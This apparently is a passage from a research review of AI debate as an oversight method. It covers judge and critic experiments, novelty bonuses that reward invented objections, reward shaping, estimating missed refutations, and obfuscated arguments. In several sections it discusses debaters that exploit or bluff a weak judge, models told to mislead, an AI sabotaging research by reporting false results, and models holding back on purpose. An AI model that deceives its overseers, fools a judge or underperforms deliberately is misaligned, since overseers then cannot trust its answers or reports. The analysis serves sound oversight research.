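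They measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and wrong answers. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict, which they call the verification rate.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (percentage points) | Verification rate, consultancy | Verification rate, debate |
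|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. It made no significant difference to the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge often summarised the critic's view instead of testing it. Simpler instructions for the judge reduced the first pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

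On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant so that consultancy used as much computing power as debate, but the extra text from the proposer's side did not close the gap for the first pair. In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and left its rate of rejecting correct answers about the same.

The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition is enough by itself. The strongest models also did best, so general ability could account for part of the pattern.

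The critics also had little reason to invent flaws, since they were free to agree with the proposer. Most of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the judge's accuracy was within three percentage points of the critic's, which suggests that the judges relied heavily on the critics. A search that rewards critiques for persuading the judge would produce many more false objections, and a judge that relies this heavily on its critic might then be less accurate than it would be alone.

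Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions before using debate to set rewards. For an archive, researchers could run this audit separately for each kind of flaw by planting known flaws, mixing in sound solutions, and measuring how often the judge accepts true and false critiques. A cell where the judge performs poorly needs another check or a human expert, because more candidates there would mostly add spurious refutations.

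In the experiment's successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not the two sides replied to each other after the first critique. A search could therefore leave out these rebuttals and use the saved calls for more critiques or more votes. Elasky and colleagues tested only the verdicts, though, and note that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

### Checks that don't need the judge

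Some critiques don't need a judge's opinion. Suppose a debater claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and the critic replies that it isn't when n = 40. A program can calculate the value and factor it almost instantly, which shows that the flaw is real and that it defeats the claim. The program gives the same answer every time, however persuasively the critique is worded.

Code offers many such opportunities. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, critics could point to an input that made a program fail. A search could run the program on that input and store the critique only if the program fails. The search still needs the correct output, which may come from a slower but reliable program or from a rule in the problem statement. Tests can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues found tests in another coding benchmark that didn't match the written task, and debate transcripts helped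 expose these mismatches.

Proof checkers do something similar for mathematics written in a formal language. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A critic that claims a step is false can submit a formal proof of its negation. A failed attempt to prove the step is much weaker evidence, because the step may be true but hard to prove. Someone has to translate the argument into the formal language, and the checker doesn't verify that the translation keeps the original meaning.

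Simple filters can reduce the judge's workload further. Rainbow Teaming's similarity filter runs before the target model and the judge, so the 24% of prompts it discards never reach either. At the same rate, the judge would see 1,520 of 2,000 critiques. A program can also reject critiques that exceed the word limit or quote a sentence the proposer never wrote, which would have caught some of the bluffs that Kenton and colleagues observed. But a filter based on shared wording can discard a new objection that resembles an old one, so removing only near-exact copies is safer.

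Programs usually can't confirm that a sample of junctions is unrepresentative or that an argument is circular. If the archive admitted only critiques that a program had confirmed, the cells for those flaws would stay empty even when the flaws were present. The archive should therefore record whether each critique was passed by a program, a proof checker, a person or the judge's votes, so that the search can use its judge calls and re-tests on the entries that depend on opinion.

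## Does rewarding variety still favour honesty?

Debate favours honesty only if a right answer earns the proposer more than a wrong one. Giving the critic a bonus for novel critiques can also change the proposer's incentives, because it changes which critiques the critic writes, and those critiques affect whether wrong answers lose.

### How a bonus changes the game

Suppose the critic earns

1 − r + λB,

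where r is the proposer's share of the verdicts, B is the critique's novelty on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on novelty. The critic can concede, raise a familiar objection, or invent a new objection that is false. The familiar objection is true of the flawed solution but not of the sound one. The judge accepts the invented objection 30% of the time, whichever solution it targets. The table gives the critic's average reward, with λ = 0.6 and B = 1 for the invented objection only.

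| Critic's choice | Sound solution, no bonus | Sound solution, bonus | Flawed solution, no bonus | Flawed solution, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar objection | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New false objection | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

When the solution is sound, inventing an objection scores higher on average than conceding, even without the variety bonus. Without the bonus, a penalty of half a point for each rejected objection would be enough to make conceding the better choice (0.30 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05). With the bonus, the penalty would have to exceed about 1.3 points.

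The bonus does more damage when the solution is flawed. Without the bonus, the critic raises the true objection and the proposer earns 0.20 on average. With it, the critic invents an objection instead and the proposer earns 0.70. The proposer earns the same for a sound solution, so it has no incentive to offer one.

In general, the critic abandons the familiar refutation when the bonus λ exceeds the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for the two refutations, here 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. If a real refutation persuades the judge 60% of the time and an empty one 50%, any λ above 0.1 is too large. The bonus therefore has to be smaller for weaker judges, which are the judges debate is meant for.

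The game also stops being constant-sum, since the two rewards now sum to 1 + λB. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) explain in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but can differ between equilibria in other games. Subtracting λB from the proposer's reward would restore the constant sum without changing the critic's preference for the invented objection. It would also give the proposer a reason to choose answers that attract only familiar objections.

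### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to give the bonus only when the judge accepts the objection, so the critic's reward is (1 − r)(1 + λB). In the example, the invented objection to the flawed solution then receives 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48, less than the 0.80 for the true one. But it also receives 0.48 against the sound solution, where conceding still receives nothing. With the weaker judge, any λ above 0.2 would again favour the invented objection, because 0.50 × (1 + λ) would exceed 0.60.

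It is safer to base the novelty bonus, like entry to an archive, on a separate check of the critique than on the verdict on the solution. If that check is reliable, rewarding novelty does little harm, because the proposer loses no matter which true refutation the critic picks.

Another option is to keep the bonus very small. *ARMS* (2026) proves that, in deterministic games, changing the rewards doesn't change the equilibria if each player still ranks the possible courses of play in the same order. With eight verdicts, r moves in steps of 0.125, so a bonus of at most 0.1 can break a tie but can't reverse the order of two unequal results. However, training responds to average rewards. If a true objection wins 60% of verdicts on average and a false one wins 55%, giving the false one a bonus of 0.1 makes it more rewarding (0.65 against 0.60).

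Training can also phase out the bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes PIES, a method that lowers the bonus's weight until it reaches zero. This restores the original rewards, but by then the critic may have learned bad behaviour or forgotten old refutations. The proposer may also keep developing new kinds of argument after the bonus has gone. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained stopped improving long before the proposer did, so the timing of the phase-out would matter.

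The safest remedy is to use variety only to decide what the critic tries, and to let the verdict alone set the reward. For example, an archive could supply an instruction such as "check whether any divisor might be zero" for two of the 16 critiques in each batch. The game keeps the same equilibria because no reward has changed.

The critic should eventually raise the objection without the instruction, but a critique written with the instruction may be very unlikely without it. Either the training update has to correct for this difference in probability, or the critic has to receive instructions during real debates too.

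### Why reward shaping cannot favour a novel critique

Reward shaping means adding rewards to help a model learn behaviour that would otherwise be rewarded only later. Badly chosen rewards can lead the model to learn something other than its task. In a well-known case, a simulated cyclist was given extra reward for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, because it received the reward on every lap.

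Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to added rewards that lacked a particular form. In the safe form, the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, the reward for each step is the change in potential. If potential is height on a hill, the cyclist gains reward going up and loses the same amount coming down, so the total for a complete lap is zero.

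Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form leave a single learner's best policies unchanged. Lu and colleagues extended the proof to games with any number of players, each with its own potential, and showed that the original and shaped games have the same Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko had published part of this result in 2011. The proof covers games that aren't constant-sum, so losing the constant sum doesn't by itself change the equilibria.

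Lu and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form may change the equilibria of at least one game. A novelty bonus might still be harmless in a particular debate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

For a critic with one turn, the safe form gives no help with novelty. The starting state s is the question together with the proposer's solution. The critic writes a critique and the debate ends. Lu and colleagues set the potential of every final state to zero, so the shaping reward is

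F = γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s).

This number depends on the solution but not on the critique. If Φ(s) = 0.4, a paraphrase, a new refutation and an irrelevant remark all lose 0.4. Training compares critiques of the same solution, so the constant cancels out.

The guarantee no longer applies if the final state's potential is set to the critique's novelty, B. The reward is then γB − Φ(s), which is an ordinary novelty bonus minus a constant.

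Treating each sentence of the critique as a separate step doesn't solve the problem either. An unusual opening sentence might earn 0.4, but the critic would lose the same 0.4 when the critique ended. Such temporary rewards can still affect learning. Lu and colleagues cite a proof by Wiewiora (2003) that, for the Q-learning algorithm, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. But the rewards would cancel out in a training method that scores only the complete critique.

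Novelty also depends on what the critic has written before, so the same critique can earn a different novelty reward at different times. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews potentials that change over time without changing the best policy, but if the final potential is zero, they still can't favour one complete critique over another. It also describes a 2015 method for converting other rewards into potential-based ones, and a 2022 finding that this conversion can alter the best policy.

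### Which variety makes a critic harder to beat?

In rock-paper-scissors, every choice loses to another, so a player needs more than one strategy. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) gives this as the basic reason for wanting variety in such games. If one strategy beat all the others, a player would need only that one. The paper distinguishes differences in what players do from differences in how they fare against opponents.

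In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) want variety in results and have no interest in "agents that lose in new and surprising ways". They prove that adding a strategy that behaves just like an existing one, or like a mixture of existing ones, does not change the range of possible results. Their example is adding a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors.

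Critiques from different categories can be duplicates in this sense. Suppose a critic of algebra solutions has three instructions, and the proposer makes three kinds of error.

| Instruction | Category | Divides by x and loses the solution 0 | Divides by x − 1 and loses the solution 1 | Squares both sides and adds a false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether any divisor might be zero | Unjustified step | Refutes | Refutes | Misses |
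| Look for a solution missing from the answer | Counterexample | Refutes | Refutes | Misses |
| Check whether squaring added a solution | Unjustified step | Misses | Misses | Refutes |

An archive sorted by category has two cells. It would keep the search for missing solutions in one and the better check for an unjustified step in the other. The divisor check refutes two of the three errors, so it would probably be the one kept. Both cells would be full, but a proposer could make the squaring error every time without being refuted.

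Suppose the critic has to pick an instruction before reading the solution. If it has only the divisor check, the proposer can always avoid being caught by making the squaring error, and adding the search for missing solutions doesn't change this. If the critic chooses at random between the divisor check and the squaring check, which belong to the same category, it catches each of the three errors half the time.

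Game theorists measure this weakness by exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain against a strategy by playing its best response. Filling more cells raises coverage but may not lower exploitability, which depends on the opponent's best way to evade all the refutations in those cells.

But two instructions that give the same results now may give different results when the proposer changes. Suppose a new solution reduces x² = 4 to x = 2. The search for missing solutions finds −2, but the divisor check finds nothing because the solution involves no division. Anyone who had deleted the search as a duplicate would miss this error.

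Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that making results more varied is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing exploitability. In their example, one player can choose rock, paper or scissors, and the other also has stronger versions of each. The second player has stored ordinary scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and has met only opponents who play rock or paper. Strong scissors scores the same as ordinary scissors against those opponents, so it looks redundant. A mixture of rock and strong rock produces a new pattern of results, so it looks like the better addition.

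Strong scissors is more useful than the mixture because it beats ordinary scissors, which the opponent hasn't tried yet. Adding strong scissors raises the player's guaranteed average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3, while adding the mixture leaves it unchanged. Yao and colleagues also warn that rewarding varied results can encourage a player to lose on purpose, since losing to a new opponent is a new result.

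They therefore measure how much a new strategy's behaviour differs from anything the player could do by mixing its stored strategies. Their method builds on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that keeps a population of strategies for each player. PSRO finds an equilibrium among the stored strategies, trains a new strategy against the opponent's side of that equilibrium, adds it to the population and repeats. The variety term affects only the training of the new strategy. The game's own payoffs then determine how often the player uses it, much as a verdict-only reward would in debate.

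In the card game Goofspiel, their method won about 62% of games on average against three alternatives. One of these, from Balduzzi and colleagues, trains each strategy mainly against opponents it already beats. It had done well in their own tests but lost to all the others here. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned that it could fill a population with narrow specialists, each exploiting a weakness found in only one opponent. An archive of objections that each apply to only one proof would have the same problem.

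Other evidence on diversity methods is mixed. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) reports lower exploitability than versions of PSRO in tens of games. *Conflux-PSRO* (2024) argues that diversity methods tend to put variety before performance, so exploitability stays high until they have explored most strategies. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports lower exploitability than Yao and colleagues' method for the same budget. Adding a small variety term to the new method's candidate-generation stage clearly improved results in a simplified form of poker, but the gains in other games were smaller or inconsistent. Each paper proposes its own method, so none of the comparisons is neutral.

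Together, they favour using variety to find candidate critiques, then keeping those that help against arguments the current collection fails to counter. But debates are decided by a judge rather than by fixed rules as in poker and Goofspiel, so a collection of critiques could be very hard to beat even if most of them are spurious.

### More randomness for both debaters

One experiment, in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), gave both sides of a debate more freedom to explore. The paper studies games with too many possible moves to list, such as all the sentences a debater could write. It measures a player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by sticking to the single best choice in every round.

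The analysis assumes that the player has an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response to the opponent's past moves. Earlier work had shown that with an exact oracle, no efficient algorithm can in general keep regret much below √N, where N is the number of moves. If the oracle adds random noise to the rewards before choosing, regret over T rounds grows only with √(T ln N). For a trillion moves, √N is a million but ln N is about 28. A little noise can therefore reduce regret a great deal in theory, although no language model is a perfect oracle.

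Chen and colleagues tested the idea on 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, the reading test that DebateQD also uses. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge, and again only the debaters could read the text. Each debate ran for up to five rounds, and the judge gave a probability for each answer after every round.

In the control version, the models always wrote their most probable next word. A second version added random noise to the probabilities that each debater saw, and a third made the debaters' writing more random. A fourth did both. All three changes increased the share of correct verdicts, and the combination increased it most (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test). There were also fewer debates in which the judge failed to choose an answer.

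Both debaters received the same changes, so the result is some evidence that wider exploration on both sides can help the honest debater, but it is weak. A standard correction for comparing three versions against the control would require a p-value below about 0.017. Chen and colleagues also did not train the models or measure whether the arguments became more varied.

### Does wider search help the honest side more?

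Wider search gives the proposer more reason to avoid flaws, because the critic is more likely to find them. But it can also find the judge's weaknesses, such as a false objection that sounds authoritative or one that takes longer to answer than to make. A dishonest proposer can also search for wrong answers with flaws that are hard to explain. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless something restricts it, such as the word limit they used. Elasky and colleagues cite 2025 research that compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best, but all four became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger, which is a concern here because better search strengthens the debaters without strengthening the judge.

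A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose each attempt has probability q of producing a true refutation if the solution is flawed, and probability w of producing a false one that fools the judge, whether or not the solution is flawed. The critic makes k independent attempts and uses any that works. The judge then rejects flawed solutions more often than sound ones by

(1 − w)^k × (1 − (1 − q)^k).

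This gap is the proposer's incentive to be right. The first factor shrinks as the critic finds more ways to fool the judge, and the second grows as the critic finds more true refutations. The left half of the table uses q = 5% and w = 1%.

| Attempts | Flawed solutions rejected | Sound solutions rejected | Flawed rejected, with rebuttal | Sound rejected, with rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% | 4% | 0.1% |
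| 10 | 46% | 10% | 34% | 1% |
| 30 | 84% | 26% | 71% | 3% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 63% | 98% | 10% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 26% |

Without a rebuttal, the gap grows to about 58 percentage points at 30 attempts and then falls to 5 points at 300. By then the critic defeats nearly everything, and the proposer gains little by being right. If false refutations were as easy to find as true ones, the gap could never exceed 25 points.

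If the judge has any weaknesses, we therefore can't rely only on real flaws being easier to find than those weaknesses, because that advantage disappears with enough attempts. The hopeful view also depends on false objections failing under further argument more often than true ones do. Irving and colleagues made this claim about lies, and here it applies to the critic as well as the proposer.

A rebuttal turn could provide that difference. If the critic makes the false objection that square roots have two values, the proposer can reply with the definition of the root sign, which the judge can look up. If the critic correctly objects that the solution divides by x without checking for zero, the proposer has no true reply that saves the solution.

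The right half of the table assumes that rebuttals defeat 90% of the false objections that would have fooled the judge, and 20% of the true ones. This lowers w to 0.1% and q to 4%. Rebuttals make the gap slightly smaller at 10 attempts, where losing some true refutations matters more, but widen it from 36 to 89 points at 100 attempts. The gap still shrinks eventually, to 74 points at 300 attempts. These rates are invented, and no published study appears to have measured them for debate.

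The closest evidence is a test in which Kenton and colleagues let the proposer answer the critic before the weakened judge gave its verdict. The judge's reliability and the proposer's accuracy stayed higher with the rebuttal than with a critique alone. The proposer was almost as accurate as it had been in debate without a rebuttal under the normal judge. In preliminary trials with the normal judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage.

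The proposer's rebuttals used rhetorical tactics, including bold text, capitals and accusations against the critic, though the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics. The improvement could therefore come partly from true replies and partly from the proposer's bluffs offsetting the critic's.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed both players to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge often accepted its claims. The proposer's accuracy nevertheless improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. False objections that succeed equally often against right and wrong answers lower the proposer's reward and make it noisier, but they don't reverse its incentive to be right. The proposer also learned to ignore the instruction without a critic, so that change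 can't be attributed to debate.

If the critic gets a wider search, the proposer should be able to search as widely for its rebuttals. Otherwise the critic could try hundreds of false objections while an honest proposer had only one chance to find a clear reply. But a dishonest proposer would use the same search to find false replies to true objections. Researchers could again use planted flaws to test which effect is larger, by measuring how the gap in rejection rates changes as both sides search more widely.

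## Can a search show that no refutation was missed?

A search can refute an argument by finding a flaw, but finding none doesn't prove that the argument is sound. Software testers have the same problem. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence, of bugs". Testers can still estimate how likely further testing is to reveal something new, and some of their methods also apply to searches for refutations.

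### Why a safety argument needs this

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI system honest. In their example, the system does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The developer trains the system through debate and argues that it will then rarely give wrong answers. To support this, the developer needs a proof that the system is mostly right whenever both debaters play close to their best, and evidence that training has made them play that well.

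Evidence that a search missed no refutation is hard to get. When rewards stop rising, training has probably converged, but perhaps not on the best play. For example, a critic that never checks for division by zero will still stop improving once it has mastered its other objections.

Buhl and colleagues call for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not missing out on high reward from strategies they haven't tried. The evidence has to cover models that hold back on purpose as well as models that never found such strategies. They say they do not currently know how to get robust guarantees and strongly expect to need new methods that examine a model's internals.

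They are still optimistic, partly because the problem is well defined. Researchers only have to decide whether a model could have earned substantially more reward, not whether it is scheming. But this helps only if the reward is sound, because if the judge is easy to fool, a model that has explored everything may have found all the ways to fool it.

### Looking for unclaimed reward

Three of their proposals come close to diversity search. One is best-of-n sampling from a trusted model, which writes many responses so that the developer can see how good the best one is. Suppose the trained critic wins 55% of verdicts on a set of solutions. The trusted model writes 64 critiques of each solution, and the best ones win 70% when they are judged again to rule out lucky scores. The trained critic could then have earned more reward than it did.

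If the best of the 64 also wins only 55%, the trusted model found nothing better, but the trusted model may be weaker than the critic. Buhl and colleagues would use this method to estimate a lower bound on how much the trained model should be able to explore. An archive search could raise that bound by making the trusted model attempt kinds of critique that it seldom writes unprompted.

Another proposal is to train a model to predict how much more a search would find if it continued. The model could learn from past searches, for example by comparing what each had found after 100 critiques with what it had found after 1,000. A prediction of almost no gain would be some evidence that the critic has run out of good critiques. But if every past search missed the same kind of flaw, the model has no example of it to learn from.

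The third is to train one debater further while holding the other fixed. Buhl and colleagues suggest training the critic against a fixed proposer. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that it was not holding back. Because the critic gains whatever reward the proposer loses, the same experiment shows how much reward the critic had been missing. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weaknesses similarly, by training opponents against a fixed version of it.

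Suppose extra training for the critic lowers the proposer's share of verdicts from 70% to 50%. The critic has learned something new, and someone must check whether it is a true refutation or a trick that works on the judge. If the share stays at 70%, the extra training may have missed the same refutations as before, since it started from the same critic. The result would be more convincing if several different models, or a critic given instructions from an archive, had also failed to lower the share.

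### What an empty cell can mean

An archive shows where a search found nothing, but a cell can be empty for several reasons, and each calls for a different check.

| Why the cell is empty | How to check |
|---|---|
| The argument has no flaw of this kind | Rule out the other explanations, or prove the argument formally |
| The search was too weak | Make more attempts, or test the search on known flaws |
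| The critic never writes this kind of critique | Count all its attempts of this kind, including rejected ones |
| The judge rejected a true refutation | Have an expert or a program re-examine the rejected critiques |

The last two checks require the search to log rejected critiques, because a standard archive discards them. The log may show that the judge rejected a correct objection 30 times, in which case more searching would only add to the rejections.

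The number of attempts also sets a rough limit on what the search could have missed. A critic with a 0.75% chance of writing a valid refutation on each independent attempt would fail 400 times in a row only about 5% of the time. After 400 failures, this critic's chance per attempt is probably below 0.75%, but another critic might write a valid refutation right away.

### Estimating what the next critique would find

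The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next sample will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance of finding a new species, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

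The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of samples, n. Suppose a critic writes 400 independent critiques of a long argument, each alleging one flaw. After checking them, an expert finds that 12 real flaws appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next critique reveals a new flaw is

f₁/n = 12/400 = 3%.

To see why this works, we can start with one flaw that appears in each critique with probability p. The chance that it appears in exactly one of n critiques is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the chance that the first n − 1 critiques miss the flaw and the last one finds it. Summing over all the flaws gives the chance that the last critique reveals a new one. With hundreds of critiques, the chance that the next critique reveals a new flaw is almost the same.

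The 3% could come from 30 unseen flaws that each have a 0.1% chance of appearing, or from 300 that each have a 0.01% chance, so it isn't the share of flaws that the critic has missed. A tester could still use the estimate to decide when to stop, stopping once it falls below an acceptable risk. In one example in *STADS*, it fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours of testing to 0.8 in a million after a day.

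The estimate also depends on who counts the flaws. If the expert is replaced by a judge that sometimes accepts invented flaws, many of these will appear only once and raise the estimate. A real flaw that the judge always rejects won't count.

The simple formula also overstates the risk when one critique reveals several flaws. Lee and Böhme instead count the samples that contain at least one flaw seen only once. If three of the 12 rare flaws came from the same critique, ten critiques contain such a flaw, and the estimate falls to 2.5%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the simple formula's.

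### Why the estimate fails for an archive search

The derivation assumes that every critique comes independently from the same source. An archive search breaks this assumption because each discovery changes what it tries next. Suppose the search stores a refutation about division and then generates 800 variations on it. They all identify the same flaw, so f₁ stays at 12 while n rises to 1,200. The estimate falls from 3% to 1%, although the variations provide no information about the rest of the argument.

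Greybox fuzzers have the same difficulty, since they keep and mutate inputs that reach new parts of a program. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, explain that the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer runs. Estimators designed for independent samples therefore greatly underestimate the risk. A tester who trusts them might need to run the search orders of magnitude longer to bring the risk down to the reported level.

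The existing corrections are crude. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for greybox fuzzing. One underestimated the chance of a discovery by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. Their own estimator overestimated it by a factor of about 30 on average. An overestimate is safer, but it may never fall far enough to justify stopping the search.

In debate, one could freeze the archive after the search, pick stored instructions at random and have the critic write new, independent critiques from them. The Good-Turing estimate would then be valid for that frozen critic, but it would not show what the search might find if it continued.

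Even a valid estimate covers only what this source of critiques can produce. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) restricts the guarantee to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, and that no general method can decide which code is unreachable. Similarly, a kind of objection that the critic never writes adds nothing to f₁, no matter how many critiques the critic samples.

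### Planting known flaws

A stronger test is to plant known flaws of every kind and count how many the search finds. Litvak (2026) did this for AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* He drew up 62 categories of error in experimental psychology and planted 100 errors in ten papers. The first set was too easy to find, so he made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes.

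The best of the 11 systems caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93, so the others found 22 that the best one missed. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times each, which revealed no additional errors. An estimate of how many errors remain can therefore be too low if it is based on repeated runs of a single critic.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. One paper, for example, no longer had its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no reviewer asked about it. An archive of refutations could easily have the same gap. If it sorts critiques by the step they attack, an objection to something missing may have no cell, because there is no sentence to quote.

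Recall can turn an empty cell into a probability. Suppose one argument in ten contains a local slip in the mathematics, and the search finds 47% of such slips, the recall that the best system achieved in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. If it finds none in a particular argument, the chance that the argument contains one anyway is

(0.1 × 0.53) / (0.1 × 0.53 + 0.9) ≈ 5.6%.

With a recall of 95%, this would be about 0.6%. Both figures ignore spurious refutations.

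Showing that recall is that high takes many planted flaws. If the search finds all 20 flaws planted in a category, its true recall could still be as low as 86% at the 95% confidence level. To show that recall is at least 95%, the search would have to find 59 out of 59. Planting 59 flaws for each of the 16 general strategies on Giovannelli and Kent's list would take 944 flaws.

For debate, researchers should record separately whether any critique identified the planted flaw and whether the judge accepted that critique. Suppose they plant 60 circular arguments, the critic identifies the flaw in 48, and the judge accepts 36 of those critiques. The search missed 12 flaws, and the judge rejected correct critiques of another 12. The benchmarks for AI reviewers measure only detection. Researchers also need to include sound arguments, as in an audit of the judge, to reveal false alarms.

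Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* warns that its planted errors may be of kinds that models notice, because language models wrote them. When it compared AI and human reviews of real papers, the human reviewers raised about nine concerns per paper that none of the AI systems flagged, often about the paper's scope or novelty.

Results also vary greatly between tests. In *FLAWS* (2025), leading models identified at most 39.1% of the errors inserted into machine-learning papers, even with ten guesses per paper. The two 2026 benchmarks used different models, papers and scoring, so their higher scores don't measure progress.

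In debate, unlike in these benchmarks, a proposer trained against a critic will tend to keep whatever flaws the critic misses, so recall on planted flaws will probably overstate recall on the proposer's own flaws. Researchers could reduce this problem by also measuring recall on the trained proposer's wrong solutions to problems with known answers, with experts locating the flaws. But this works only for flaws that experts can find.

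### Flaws that neither debater can find

Some arguments contain a flaw that no practical search will find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). In their tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice still claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which.

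Under the original rules, Bob has to pick a range to dispute. He picks the false one only one time in ten, and Alice then divides that range into ten more. He picks the false range in all three rounds in one debate in a thousand, so training would need about a thousand debates to produce one such success.

More variety doesn't help Bob here. He could try every range and every style of objection, but each attempt would still be a guess, and a wrong guess gives no hint about where the factor lies. The archive therefore has no stepping stones. A Good-Turing estimate would be zero because no critique has found a flaw, and recall on planted flaws would measure only how well the critic finds flaws that somebody could locate.

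In this case, Bob could ignore the ranges and refute the conclusion by showing the judge the result of the fast test. The problem is serious when no such shortcut exists. Often none does, because the debater's reason for doubting a conclusion is an impression formed from many examples, which the judge can't check.

Requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person can check, as a 2024 protocol does, would also remove the problem. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full version can be far too long to produce, even when an AI system can check a short version. Debates therefore have to follow one path through the argument, which makes obfuscation possible.

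### Doubting an argument without locating its flaw

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because Alice has to find the errors in his probabilities.

In the example, Bob gives almost no chance to Alice's claim that x is prime, so she earns almost nothing for her opening answer. He also says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. Alice can now earn reward only by picking a range and correctly saying whether 90% is too low or too high.

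Suppose she says that it is too low, and the judge can check the claim she picks. If the claim is true, she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it is false, she loses 0.9. Since she doesn't know where the factor is, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. So she can't benefit from an argument whose flaw she can't locate, and Bob wins without locating it either.

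Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob exists for any strategy Alice uses, and that he needs computing effort comparable to hers. The bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the proof is useful only when each round has few claims.

An honest Alice can also lose. If she needs all 100 steps to be true, Bob can give each step a 1% chance of being false and claim that one of them is certainly false. To win, she then has to rely on very small errors in his probabilities. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts.

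Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

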